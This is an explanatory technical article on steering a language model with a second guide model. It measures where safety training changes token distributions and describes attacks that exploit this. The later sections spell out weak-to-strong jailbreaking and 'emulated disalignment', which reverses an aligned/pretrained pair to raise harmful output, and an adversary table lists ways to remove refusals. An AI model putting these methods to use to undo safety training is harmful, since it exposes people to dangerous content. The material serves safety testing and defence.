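# Attacks that exploit disagreement between a base model and its steering model

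## How one model steers another, and who can interfere

Decoding-time steering changes what a language model writes by running a second model beside it, without retraining the first. The first is called the base model. The second is the guide, which may reweight the base model's next-word probabilities, score its drafts or block its text. The two models and the rule that joins them form a combined system. Developers build such systems because retraining a large model is expensive, because they have no access to its weights, or because they want a safety check they can adjust without changing the base model.

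A base model and its guide are trained differently, so they sometimes prefer different next words for the same text. This disagreement is what makes the guide useful, since a guide that always agreed would change nothing. An adversary can also exploit it. If the base model tends to comply with a request and the guide misjudges it, the system may produce harmful output. If the guide scores a harmless request as dangerous, the user gets a needless refusal. Where one model checks another's drafts, frequent disagreement slows the service.

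### Predicting and choosing the next token

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the phrase "so long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. If it draws "all", the most likely next token is "the", at 0.77. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a steering model that changes one early token also changes the input for all the later ones.

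A model first gives each token in its vocabulary a logit, a raw score that can take any value. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results over the vocabulary. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit changes none of them, and a token whose logit is 2.3 higher than another's is about ten times as probable, whatever the two logits are. The logarithm of a token's probability, called its log probability, differs from its logit by a constant that is the same for every token, so steering formulas can use either.

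Most systems adjust the next-token distribution before sampling from it. Dividing all logits by a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature near 0 is effectively greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) groups these settings with steering by a second model, as adapters that reshape the distribution.

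The tokens a model favours depend on its training. Pretraining on a very large body of text produces a pretrained model, which continues text of any kind. Further training on instructions and human preferences between responses can produce a safety-aligned model, which is trained to refuse harmful requests. Jurafsky and Martin use "base model" for a model that has only been pretrained. In a combined system, the base model is the model the guide acts on, and it may well be safety-aligned already.

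### Four ways to join two models

The most direct method is to add the guide's log probabilities to the base model's logits at every step, before sampling. Both models receive the same text, and a number called the guide strength sets how much weight the guide gets. Often the guide is a pair of models, an "expert" trained on the wanted kind of text and an "anti-expert" trained on the unwanted kind, and the correction is the difference between their logits.

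A reward model outputs a score for the quality or safety of a text, rather than probabilities. In reward-augmented decoding, which Welleck and colleagues describe, the system appends each of the base model's k most likely tokens to the text in turn and scores each result with the reward model. It then adds the scores to the tokens' logits and samples the next token. In another arrangement, the base model writes several complete drafts on its own, and the system uses the reward scores to choose which one the user sees.

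A guard model is a classifier that reads a prompt, a response or both, and decides whether to block. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier does not determine what the system should write instead. Their method blocks individual tokens. For each candidate token, a classifier estimates the probability that the finished response will be safe if the base model continues from there. The system removes every token whose estimate falls below a threshold and rescales the probabilities of the remaining tokens.

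With exact values, that filter can never lower the expected safety of a response. It can disturb responses that would have been safe anyway, but Einbinder and colleagues prove an upper bound on how often. For a base model that is safe nine times in ten on every prompt, the bound is 11% of safe responses at a threshold of 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.1. In practice the values come from a trained estimate, which can break the bound, so the researchers recalibrate the threshold on a held-out set of safe responses.

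Draft-and-verify systems, or speculative decoding, combine two models to generate text faster. A small model writes a block of tokens one at a time. The large model then computes, in a single pass over the block, what it would have chosen at each position. The system keeps the block up to the first mismatch and continues from there. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, measured the speedup with a 7-billion-parameter model that drafted for a combination built around a 70-billion-parameter one. On everyday prompts, the rate rose from 6.0 tokens a second to 13.8 with blocks of eight, then dropped to 12.1 with blocks of sixteen. The samples were identical to those from ordinary generation, so disagreement between drafter and verifier slowed generation without changing the text.

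These arrangements can also be combined. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) uses a reward model with drafts from a small model and cuts waiting time by up to 28%. The method approximates the output of the large model under reward guidance but does not guarantee identical samples.

### The general steering rule

Reweighting, scoring and blocking share one formula:

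p(token) = p_base(token) × exp(strength × score(token)) ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the products over the whole vocabulary, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Einbinder and colleagues give the rule in this form for a safety score. At strength 0, the exponential equals 1 and the base model's distribution is unchanged. As the strength grows, probability moves towards high-scoring tokens.

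The arrangements differ in what they use as the score. For an expert pair, the score is the expert's log probability minus the anti-expert's. For a reward model, it is the reward, and for a classifier, it is the log probability that the text has the desired property. A hard block also fits this form, with a score of 0 for permitted tokens and minus infinity for forbidden ones.

The exponential follows from a trade-off. Suppose a developer wants a distribution q that earns a high average score but stays close to the base model. The usual measure of distance from the base model is KL divergence, the average of log(q/p_base) under q, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. The developer's objective is then to maximise the average score minus λ times the KL divergence. At the optimum, score − λ log(q/p_base) must be the same for every token, because otherwise shifting a little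 probability from one token to another would increase the objective. Solving for q gives p_base × exp(score/λ), up to rescaling, so the guide strength is 1/λ.

In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start from this result for whole responses and caution that a particular steering method may be unable to reach the ideal distribution. Token-by-token steering has a similar gap. The exact rule for whole responses needs a Z that sums over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, so Mitchell and colleagues rescale at each token instead. Because of these gaps, a proof about the ideal rule does not automatically apply to a system built in practice.

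For example, suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with base probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. At strength 1, the guide multiplies the first probability by 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged, so its scores are −2.3, 0 and 0. The products are 0.07, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.37, and dividing each by 0.37 gives the new probabilities. At strength 2, the factor of 0.1 applies twice, so the products are 0.007, 0.2 and 0.1, which sum to 0.307.

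| Guide strength | Token A | Token B | Token C | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.08 |

Token B stays twice as likely as token C throughout. The guide suppressed A, but the base model's probabilities determined what replaced it. If B is a synonym of A, the suppression has achieved very little.

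Greedy decoding would hide most of this. A and B tie at a strength of about 0.54. Below that strength, the system always picks A, as the base model would, and above it the system never does. A small change in strength could therefore make the same guide look useless or perfect in a test at temperature 0.

Strength also multiplies the guide's errors. Einbinder and colleagues calculate that if each score is off by at most η, the steered probability of any set of tokens can differ from its value under exact scores by up to tanh(strength × η ÷ 2). For errors of up to 0.1, the maximum is 5 percentage points at strength 1 and 46 at strength 10. With a hard threshold instead, small errors have no effect on tokens whose values are well away from the threshold, but they can flip a token close to it from forbidden to permitted. An adversary who chooses the text has some influence over those values.

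### Why suppression is easier than revival

The formula can raise or lower a token's weight by the same factor, but the effects differ because the base model's probabilities span many orders of magnitude. Suppose a guide's scores run from 0 to 1, as estimates of safety do, and its strength is set to 5. It can then change a token's odds relative to all the others by at most a factor of *e* to the fifth power, about 148. That is enough to lower a token's probability from 0.7 to 0.015, but it raises a one-in-a-million token only to about one in 6,700. Raising that token to even odds would take a strength of nearly 14, and by then the errors in the scores would dominate everything else.

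*DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) cuts the base model's distribution down to its most likely tokens before adding the steering model's scores. Discarded tokens have probability zero, so the steering model cannot bring them back. This keeps the text fluent by excluding unlikely tokens that would make it incoherent. The drawback for safety is that the steering model also cannot restore the opening words of a refusal if they were discarded.

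Guides with unbounded scores are an exception to the rule of thumb. The ratio between two models' probabilities has no upper limit and can become very large when the lower one is close to zero. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) steered large pretrained models with a small model that had learned to end its answers to arithmetic problems with a marker of four hash signs. More than 99.7% of the steered answers used the marker, although only the small model had seen that format in its fine-tuning. They conclude that this type of guide can make even extremely unlikely tokens the most likely.

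Mitchell and colleagues saw the same property as a hazard, because it may promote tokens whose probabilities the models have estimated badly. They therefore turned off the correction for tokens outside the small fine-tuned model's set of most likely tokens. Factual errors per prompt fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with the loosest cutoff but rose to about 0.35 with two tighter ones. However, these were ordinary questions, not ones chosen to provoke the problem. To know which tokens a guide can revive, a tester has to find out whether the guide's scores are capped and whether truncation happens before or after the guide is applied.

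### From expert pairs to proxy-tuning

DExperts set the pattern in 2021. Liu and colleagues steered GPT-2 Large with two fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, an expert trained on about 1.4 million non-toxic online comments and an anti-expert trained on 160,000 toxic ones. They generated 25 continuations for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. Steering reduced the chance that an automatic scorer rated at least one of the 25 as toxic from 52% to 13%. Guides much smaller than the base model did as well on toxicity (12%), with some loss of fluency, and about 650 toxic comments were enough to match the best earlier method. The method also worked without access to the base model's weights. OpenAI's interface at the time returned log probabilities for the 100 most likely tokens, and with these the same guides reduced the figure for a GPT-3 model from 52% to 11%.

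Emulated fine-tuning, introduced in 2023, offered an interpretation of this arithmetic. Mitchell and colleagues treat the difference in log probabilities between a fine-tuned model and its pretrained version as a "behavior delta", a record of what fine-tuning changed. Adding the delta from a small pair to a large pretrained model then imitates fine-tuning the large model. They justify this by showing that every fine-tuned model is the exact solution to the trade-off between reward and KL divergence if the reward is the log ratio between that model and its pretrained version. An expert pair can therefore serve as a reward model. In their tests, the combination captured nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy that a large fine-tuned model has over a small one. They also blended a delta for helpfulness with one for harmlessness and adjusted the balance at run time, which is convenient for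 an operator and equally convenient for anyone else who gains access to the setting.

In 2024, Liu and colleagues tested the same equation on standard benchmarks, calling the method proxy-tuning. They used a pair of 7-billion-parameter models to steer the 70-billion-parameter pretrained version of Llama 2, an open-weight model family, and closed 88% of the gap between it and the directly tuned 70-billion version. The steering models need not come from the base model's family, but all the models must share a vocabulary. The results suggest that a safety-aligned model's way of responding transfers more completely than its skill. On prompts that invite hateful text, the share of toxic responses fell from 67% to zero, matching direct tuning, but on arithmetic word problems the steered model got only 32% right, against 52% for the directly tuned one.

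In the same experiments, answers to questions built around popular misconceptions became steadily more truthful as the steering strength rose, but their informativeness peaked at a strength of 0.4 and then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that heavy steering makes the system decline to answer more often, which is called over-refusal when the request is harmless.

Later safety guides target refusals directly. In *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a judge model classifies a question and its image together as safe or unsafe. For the first few tokens, the system then raises the logits of typical refusal words if the verdict is unsafe and lowers them if it is safe. Lowering them is meant to prevent over-refusal, but a mistaken "safe" verdict can leave the combined system less likely to refuse than the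 base model alone.

The same arithmetic can worsen behaviour as well as improve it. *Weak-to-Strong Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that model pairs can undo safety training in open models.

### What an adversary may control

Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by what the adversary can change: the input text, the system prompt, the model's weights or the decoding parameters. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) adds adversaries who may never take part in a conversation, such as suppliers of fine-tuning data, people who tamper with model files or tokenizers, and insiders with access to deployment settings. A combined system is more exposed to these adversaries than a single model because the steering model has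 its own training data, files and settings.

Who can interfere depends most on access to the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the guide or the guard model, so its safety depends on its own training. Users reach a closed-weight model only through an interface, and the operator decides what it exposes. Welleck and colleagues observe that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold next-token distributions, partly for security. Many still let callers ban tokens or add a bias to chosen logits, and some systems can force the output into a set format. A caller can use a forced format as a hard guide, because every token that would break the format gets probability zero.

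The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack gets a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. It should be reported with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses, because a system that refuses everything would block every attack. Both rates are most informative about a defence when the attack is adaptive, meaning that its designer knew the defence, because an attack written for the base model alone is an easy test for the steering model.

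An adversary's options narrow as access shrinks from weights to plain text, while tampering with the guide is a separate route.

| The adversary controls | What this allows | What the defender still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the base model | Running it with no guide or guard model; further training that removes refusals; combining it with other models that share its vocabulary | Training before release; the choice of which models to release, and in what pairs; safeguards on the defender's own hosted service |
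| Decoding | Changing temperature or truncation; drawing many samples until a rare answer appears; on the adversary's own hardware, replacing the steering rule | On a hosted service, the permitted range of each setting, the order of truncation and steering, and checks on the finished text |
| Log probabilities, to read | Seeing how close the system came to a different answer; estimating disagreement; reweighting the returned tokens with an outside guide | How many values to return, and whether they date from before or after steering; limits on queries |
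| Output format | Ruling out tokens, in some cases every token that could begin a refusal | Which formats to accept; a reserved place for refusals; a guard model that reads the completed output |
| Text only | Searching for wording that the guide misjudges; planting instructions in documents that the system will read; causing needless refusals or slow drafting | Both models, the joining rule, the guide strength and all settings; rate limits and monitoring |
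| The guide itself | Lowering its strength, skewing its scores or hiding a trigger in it, by way of training data, model files or insider access | The base model's own safety training; signed files, access controls and audit logs; a separate guard model |

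## Measuring how far the guide and the base model disagree

To measure disagreement, a tester gives both models the same text and compares the probabilities they assign to the next token. This needs no steering, so the tester can do it before joining the models. KL divergence measures how much the two distributions differ overall at each position. The overlap of the top ten tokens shows whether the models rank the same tokens highest, and the refusal gap shows how strongly a model favors refusal at the first token of its response.

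### Computing the measurements

To find the KL divergence at position k, both models read the prompt and the first k − 1 tokens of a response. If P is the guide's distribution for the next token and Q is the base model's, then

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(token) × ln(P(token) ÷ Q(token))

Suppose a response can open with only two tokens, one refusing and one complying. On a harmful request, the guide assigns them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, and the base model assigns them 0.40 and 0.60. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.40) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.60), which is 0.82 − 0.12, or about 0.70. At a later position, the guide's probabilities are 0.50 and 0.50, and the base model's are 0.45 and 0.55. The divergence there is about 0.005, roughly 140 times smaller.

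The result depends on the order of the models. Swapping P and Q at the first token changes it from 0.70 to 1.14, so figures from two studies are comparable only if they were computed in the same direction.

Testers usually average over many examples. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, gives the standard formula, which sums the divergences at position k and divides by the number of examples. Only responses of at least k tokens can contribute, so the averages at late positions come from fewer and longer responses. If both models are given a harmful answer written in advance, the curve shows whether the guide would still favour a refusal after such an answer has begun, whereas if they are given a refusal, it shows only whether they would finish it in the same way.

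To measure top-ten overlap, the tester lists each model's ten most likely tokens and counts those on both lists, so seven shared tokens make an overlap of 70%. The count ignores order and probability. In the example above, the models overlap completely because they have the same two candidates, although the guide would nearly always refuse and the base model would usually comply. Overlap is most useful for systems that truncate the base model's distribution before steering, because the guide can then only reorder the remaining tokens.

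*Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) defines the refusal gap as the highest logit among a list of refusing openings, such as "Sorry", minus the highest logit among a list of complying ones, such as "Certainly". Using log probabilities instead of logits gives the same gap.

| | First token | Later token |
|---|---|---|
| Guide, refuse / comply | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.50 / 0.50 |
| Base model, refuse / comply | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.45 / 0.55 |
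| KL divergence, guide from base model | 0.70 | 0.005 |
| Shared tokens among the top two | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Refusal gap of the guide | ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.9 | not defined |
| Refusal gap of the base model | ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = −0.4 | not defined |

Unlike KL divergence, the refusal gap has a sign, which is positive when the model leans towards refusing. It is also in the same units as a guide's scores, so steering that raised the refusing token by 3.3 relative to the complying one would raise this base model's gap from −0.4 to 2.9.

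### Where in a response models disagree

Zhao and colleagues' attack on open models relies on early disagreement. They compared the safety-aligned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with a copy fine-tuned to answer over 95% of malicious questions. Across 500 samples, the average KL divergence between the two models was high at the start of the response and fell as the response grew longer. The models shared more than half of their top ten tokens, and the overlap rose with length. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safe model's predictions were therefore similar to the unsafe model's.

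The unsafe model started as a copy of the 7-billion-parameter safe model. A 13-billion-parameter safe model diverged further from the unsafe model than the 7-billion one did, which Zhao and colleagues take as a sign of stronger resistance to harmful requests. But part of the extra distance may come from comparing models of different sizes.

Researchers have found the same pattern in open models newer than Llama 2 (2023). *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones for Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts. *SafeCOMM* (2025) reports high divergence in the first few tokens, followed by quick convergence, in three models fine-tuned on telecommunications data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026)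 compares Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model from Alibaba, with a copy given a safety instruction. On 500 harmful examples, the divergence peaked within the first 10 tokens and decayed after the 30th. These measurements require the full next-token distributions, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them on the largest commercial models.

Some of the decline is unrelated to safety. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) counts the positions where two models rank different tokens first, a measure related to the match ratio that some safety guides use as a trigger. Between instruction-tuned models and their pretrained versions, these mismatches become rarer as the response grows, because a longer context allows fewer continuations. A tester therefore needs a second curve for harmless requests, since only the difference between the two curves can count as evidence about safety.

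The models often disagree about tokens that are not harmful words. Bach and colleagues listed the tokens that a pretrained model favours more than its safety-aligned version does, and found mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Fu and colleagues measured the largest divergence on complying openers such as "Sure" and "Here", and on title and bold-type markers. Some of this formatting may matter, since full answers commonly begin with a bold title. Still, a tester cannot tell from a high KL value alone whether the models disagree about complying or about layout.

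The recent evidence on top-token overlap comes from reasoning training. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined only positions where reinforcement learning had clearly shifted a model's distribution. Even there, the trained model's first choice was among the original model's top three more than 80% of the time under one training method and more than 90% under another. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used the same kind of ranking to compare aligned chat models with their pretrained versions. If safety training also works mainly by reordering candidates, the token that would reverse a decision is often near the top of the list, so a modest correction can make it the first choice.

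### How safety training changes the refusal gap

Li and Liu measured the refusal gap on 520 harmful prompts, before and after safety training, in the smallest model they used from each of three families. Depending on the family, between 97.5% and 99.8% of the prompts had a wider gap after training.

| Model | Median gap, pretrained | Median gap, safety-aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 1.5 |
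| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 12.7 |
| gemma-2-2b | 2.4 | 14.8 |

They also checked that the first token is the right place to look for a refusal. Under greedy decoding, that token was on their list of refusing tokens for 92% to 99% of the prompts. Most of the remaining responses opened with a preamble and refused several tokens later, so measuring only the first token misses those refusals.

Li and Liu warn that the gap's scale depends on the tokenizer and the word lists, so the gap is suitable for comparisons within one model but not across models with different tokenizers. The table therefore does not show that Gemma is ten times as safe as Qwen. Zero is not a natural boundary between safe and unsafe either, since two of the pretrained models already had positive medians. The gap also uses only the most probable token on each list, so a model that spreads its probability over five complying openings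 can have a positive gap and still comply more often than it refuses.

The median gap is also a poor measure of the risk from an adversary, who can look for the prompts with the smallest gap. Safety training widened the gap on 97.5% of 520 prompts, but not on the other 13. A tester should report those cases and the lowest gaps as well as the median.

### Shallow safety alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) uses the early peak in KL divergence to argue that current models have shallow safety alignment, meaning that safety training changes a model's distribution mainly over the first few output tokens, just enough to start a refusal. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001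 and leaves the second at 0.9. The probability of the harmful answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009, but anything that gets the model past the first token raises it to 0.9.

Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between safety-aligned and pretrained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma on harmful answers to 330 instructions, and found it was much higher in the first few tokens. When they made the pretrained models begin their responses with a short refusal, Llama 2's rate of harmful responses fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording, and Gemma's fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%, so a few opening words had much of the effect of safety training. The safety-aligned Llama 2 continued harmfully 42% of the time when its response already contained five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% of the time when it contained forty.

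When a guide is built from an expert and an anti-expert, the KL divergence of the expert from the anti-expert is the average of the guide's scores over the tokens the expert would choose. Where the divergence has fallen close to zero, the guide barely changes those tokens. Zhao and colleagues note that the ratio between their two small models' probabilities approaches 1 as the text grows, so the large model continues largely on its own. A safety guide made from shallowly aligned models would weaken in the same way and have the least effect in the middle of a harmful answer.

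One explanation for the shallowness is the training data. Qi and colleagues point out that people rarely write examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning rarely produces them either, because a model that always opens with a refusal never generates a harmful opening.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an argument about gradients, the signals that adjust a model's weights in training. With the usual training loss, the size of the gradient on the correct token's logit is 1 minus the token's current probability. If a pretrained model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the gradient's size is 0.95. If, once that word is in place, the model gives the next one a probability of 0.99, the size is only 0.01, so training on the later tokens barely changes the model.

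The theorem assumes that the next token is nearly certain after the opening, but the measured effect is weaker. In Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening and levelled off at around 0.5. The push at later positions would therefore still be about half its maximum. The mechanism probably contributes to shallow alignment, but it seems too weak to be the whole cause.

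### Attempts to deepen it

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on examples in which a response starts harmfully and then refuses, mixed with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. This raised the KL divergence at later positions. When 5 to 40 tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, the attack success rate fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5% in a standard comparison.

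*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a more specific measure than KL divergence. For each token in an unsafe response, it measures how far the log probability falls below the unaligned model's. At positions 20 to 100, the paper's training method raised the average gap from 3.3 to 9.0. With natural logarithms, a typical token at those positions went from about 27 times to about 8,000 times less likely than in the unaligned model.

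Deeper training still has a limit. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Gemma 2 that had been trained on recovery examples. With 500 tokens of harmful text already in the response, it refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the benchmark, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic that resisted shorter openings well, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. The gains from recovery training were also fragile, as a short round of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the trained model's refusal rate after 100 tokens from 90% to 10%.

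Zhang and colleagues propose checking the response as the model writes it. At intervals, a simple classifier reads the model's internal activations and stops the response if they indicate harm. The method blocked nearly all the 500-token cases on Gemma 2 and flagged 0.4% of a set of harmless prompts with alarming keywords. The classifier needs access to activations, so it suits an operator who runs the model.

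Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage inside a refusal can turn the rest of the response harmful, even after many safe tokens. They therefore argue that depth is the wrong target, and train the model to resume refusing from any position.

Other researchers deepen the effect without further training. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) describes a method that optimises an initial response over repeated steps. Refusal wording emerged at all positions together, not only in the first few tokens. Bach and colleagues used the pretrained version of a safety-aligned Llama 3.1 as an anti-expert, penalising every token that it favoured more than the aligned model did. Harmful continuations after a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. The KL divergence from the pretrained model rose to between 6 and 10 throughout the response, but this adds little evidence of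 safety beyond the attack result, because subtracting the pretrained model's preferences increases the divergence by construction.

Two recent training methods produce divergence curves without the usual early peak. *SAVeR$^2$* reports a divergence that stays high on safety data throughout the reasoning and the answer, and very low on general data. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, trained models to assess the user's intent and state a decision before replying. The divergence that training introduced was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe, which shows that the peak marks a point of control. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average share of safe responses to multi-turn attacks rose from 60% to 90%, while over-refusal on one benchmark rose from 10% to 20%. A tester who looked only at the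 first ten tokens of such a model's output could miss most of what safety training had changed.

### What disagreement does not show

Large disagreement may mean that the guide is working as intended. In the worked example, a developer would welcome the divergence of 0.70, because the guide favours refusing a harmful request that the base model would probably answer. If the request were harmless, the same probabilities would still give 0.70, but the disagreement would suggest over-refusal. Because the divergence doesn't show which response is right, the tester has to label each request as harmful or harmless and report the two groups separately.

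Small disagreement can be more dangerous than large disagreement because it produces no unusual measurements. Suppose both models give refusal a probability of 0.10 and compliance 0.90 on a harmful request. The KL divergence is zero and the overlap is complete. If the system adds the guide's log probabilities to the base model's logits at strength 1, the two sets of probabilities are multiplied and the chance of a refusal drops from 10% to about 1%. Two models with similar training data are likely to share such errors, which an adversary can exploit without any disagreement between the models.

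A wide refusal gap can also mislead. *No, of course I can!* (Kazdan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can open with a refusal and still give a harmful answer, so the tester also needs a judge to score complete responses. Ma and colleagues compared several model judges and found only moderate agreement on individual responses, so a result that depends on a single judge needs confirmation from a second.

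## Testing what a released pair of models allows

Developers of open-weight models often publish a pretrained model together with its safety-aligned version. Anyone who downloads both can compute how safety training changed the probability of each token and use that difference to steer the output. Bach and colleagues used it to strengthen refusals, but reversing its sign weakens them. Testing the aligned model alone will not reveal this risk, because an attacker uses that model only as a reference to steer away from.

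### The implicit reward

Take one prompt, and let p_pre(y) and p_aligned(y) be the probabilities that the two models assign to a whole response y. If safety training maximised a reward r while keeping the model close to its pretrained version, the general steering rule gives

p_aligned(y) = p_pre(y) × exp(r(y)) ÷ Z

with the guide strength absorbed into r. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

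r(y) = log p_aligned(y) − log p_pre(y) + log Z

Z depends on the prompt but not on the response, so it cancels whenever two responses to the same prompt are compared. The comparison then depends only on the implicit reward, which is the difference between the two models' log probabilities for a response. An outsider can compute it without seeing the developer's reward model or preference data.

The algebra works for any pair of models, whatever the training did, so it cannot show that the implicit reward tracks safety. Zhou and colleagues checked this on an Anthropic dataset that gives a preferred and a rejected response to each harmful query. In all four model families they tried, safe responses tended to get higher implicit rewards than harmful ones. Their plots cover only the lowest 15% of the scores, so this evidence doesn't extend to the rest of the distribution. A tester can repeat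 the check on existing responses, without generating any harmful text.

### Reversing the sign

Now suppose that someone wants the pretrained model to earn as little of this reward as possible while staying close to its original distribution. The same rule applies with a minus sign. At strength α, the solution is

p_reversed(y) = p_pre(y) × exp(−α × r(y)) ÷ Z′ = p_pre(y)^(1+α) ÷ p_aligned(y)^α ÷ Z″

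where Z′ and Z″ only rescale the probabilities. Zhou and colleagues call the method emulated disalignment, because it imitates the result of training a model to be unsafe but involves no training.

The result so far is exact, but it applies to whole responses. Zhou and colleagues approximate it by applying the formula to each next-token distribution, as Mitchell and colleagues do.

Under the exact rule, an opening token's weight depends on everything that could follow it, while under the per-token rule it depends only on the token itself. At strength 1, the exact weight equals the per-token weight multiplied by the sum of p_pre² ÷ p_aligned over all continuations. If the models assign the same probability to every continuation, the sum is 1 and the rules coincide. If the pretrained model gives two continuations probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the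 sum is about 2.8, and the per-token rule leaves out that factor. Since disagreement usually shrinks soon after the opening, the per-token rule should be a good approximation for shallowly aligned models and a worse one for models with deeper safety training.

Suppose the pretrained model complies with a harmful request with probability 0.60 and refuses with probability 0.40, while the aligned model complies with probability 0.05 and refuses with probability 0.95. At strength 1, the new weights are 0.60² ÷ 0.05 = 7.2 for complying and 0.40² ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.168 for refusing. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives a probability of complying of about 0.98.

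| Aligned model, comply / refuse | Implicit reward for complying | Weights after reversal, comply / refuse | Probability of complying after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 / 0.70 | −0.7 | 1.2 / 0.229 | 0.840 |
| 0.05 / 0.95 | −2.5 | 7.2 / 0.168 | 0.977 |
| 0.01 / 0.99 | −4.1 | 36 / 0.162 | 0.996 |

The safest aligned model produces the most compliant reversal, because the formula divides by the probability that the aligned model assigns to complying. Stronger alignment can therefore make the reversal more harmful, but how much an adversary gains depends on how often the pretrained model already complies. Here it complied six times in ten, so the reversal in the last row raises the probability of complying by about 0.4 over running the pretrained model alone.

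The same result can be written in terms of the refusal gap. At strength 1, the reversed gap is twice the pretrained model's gap minus the aligned model's gap. In the middle row, that is 2 × (−0.4) − 2.9, or about −3.8 using the unrounded gaps. A tester who has already measured both gaps can compute this for every harmful prompt without sampling a response. The reversed gap predicts only how a response opens, and a response that opens by complying may still be useless.

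### How harmful the reversed models were

Zhou and colleagues tested four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models from the Llama 1, Llama 2, Mistral and Alpaca families. They drew 200 harmless and 200 harmful queries from each of three datasets and used two automatic judges. OpenAI's moderation tool read only the response, while Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, also read the query. Emulated disalignment had the highest rate of harmful responses in 43 of the 48 combinations of family, dataset, query type and judge. The five exceptions all involved harmful queries scored by the moderation tool.

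All the methods in the comparison used a hostile system prompt. One needed no aligned model, because it contrasted the pretrained model under a hostile prompt with the same model under a benign one.

| Family | Aligned model, hostile prompt | Pretrained model, hostile prompt | Pretrained model, two prompts contrasted | Emulated disalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 5.5% | 19.5% | 26.4% | 32.0% |
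| Llama 2 | 2.1% | 21.3% | 28.0% | 37.0% |
| Mistral | 11.1% | 15.3% | 16.9% | 27.0% |
| Alpaca | 9.0% | 27.4% | 47.5% | 57.6% |

For Llama 2, the average harmfulness rate rose by 15.7 percentage points, from 21.3% for the pretrained model to 37.0%. Contrasting two prompts would have produced 6.7 of those points, leaving 9.0 from the aligned model. Only Alpaca's rate doubled. The others rose by factors of 1.6 to 1.8, although Zhou and colleagues summarise their results as a doubling of harmfulness.

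The averages include harmless queries, so they understate what an adversary would get from harmful ones. On the harmful queries, Llama Guard flagged 48% to 60% of the reversed Llama 2's responses, depending on the dataset, and 35% to 45% of the pretrained model's. The judges disagreed widely. On one set of harmful queries, the moderation tool flagged 36% of the reversed model's responses and Llama Guard flagged 60%.

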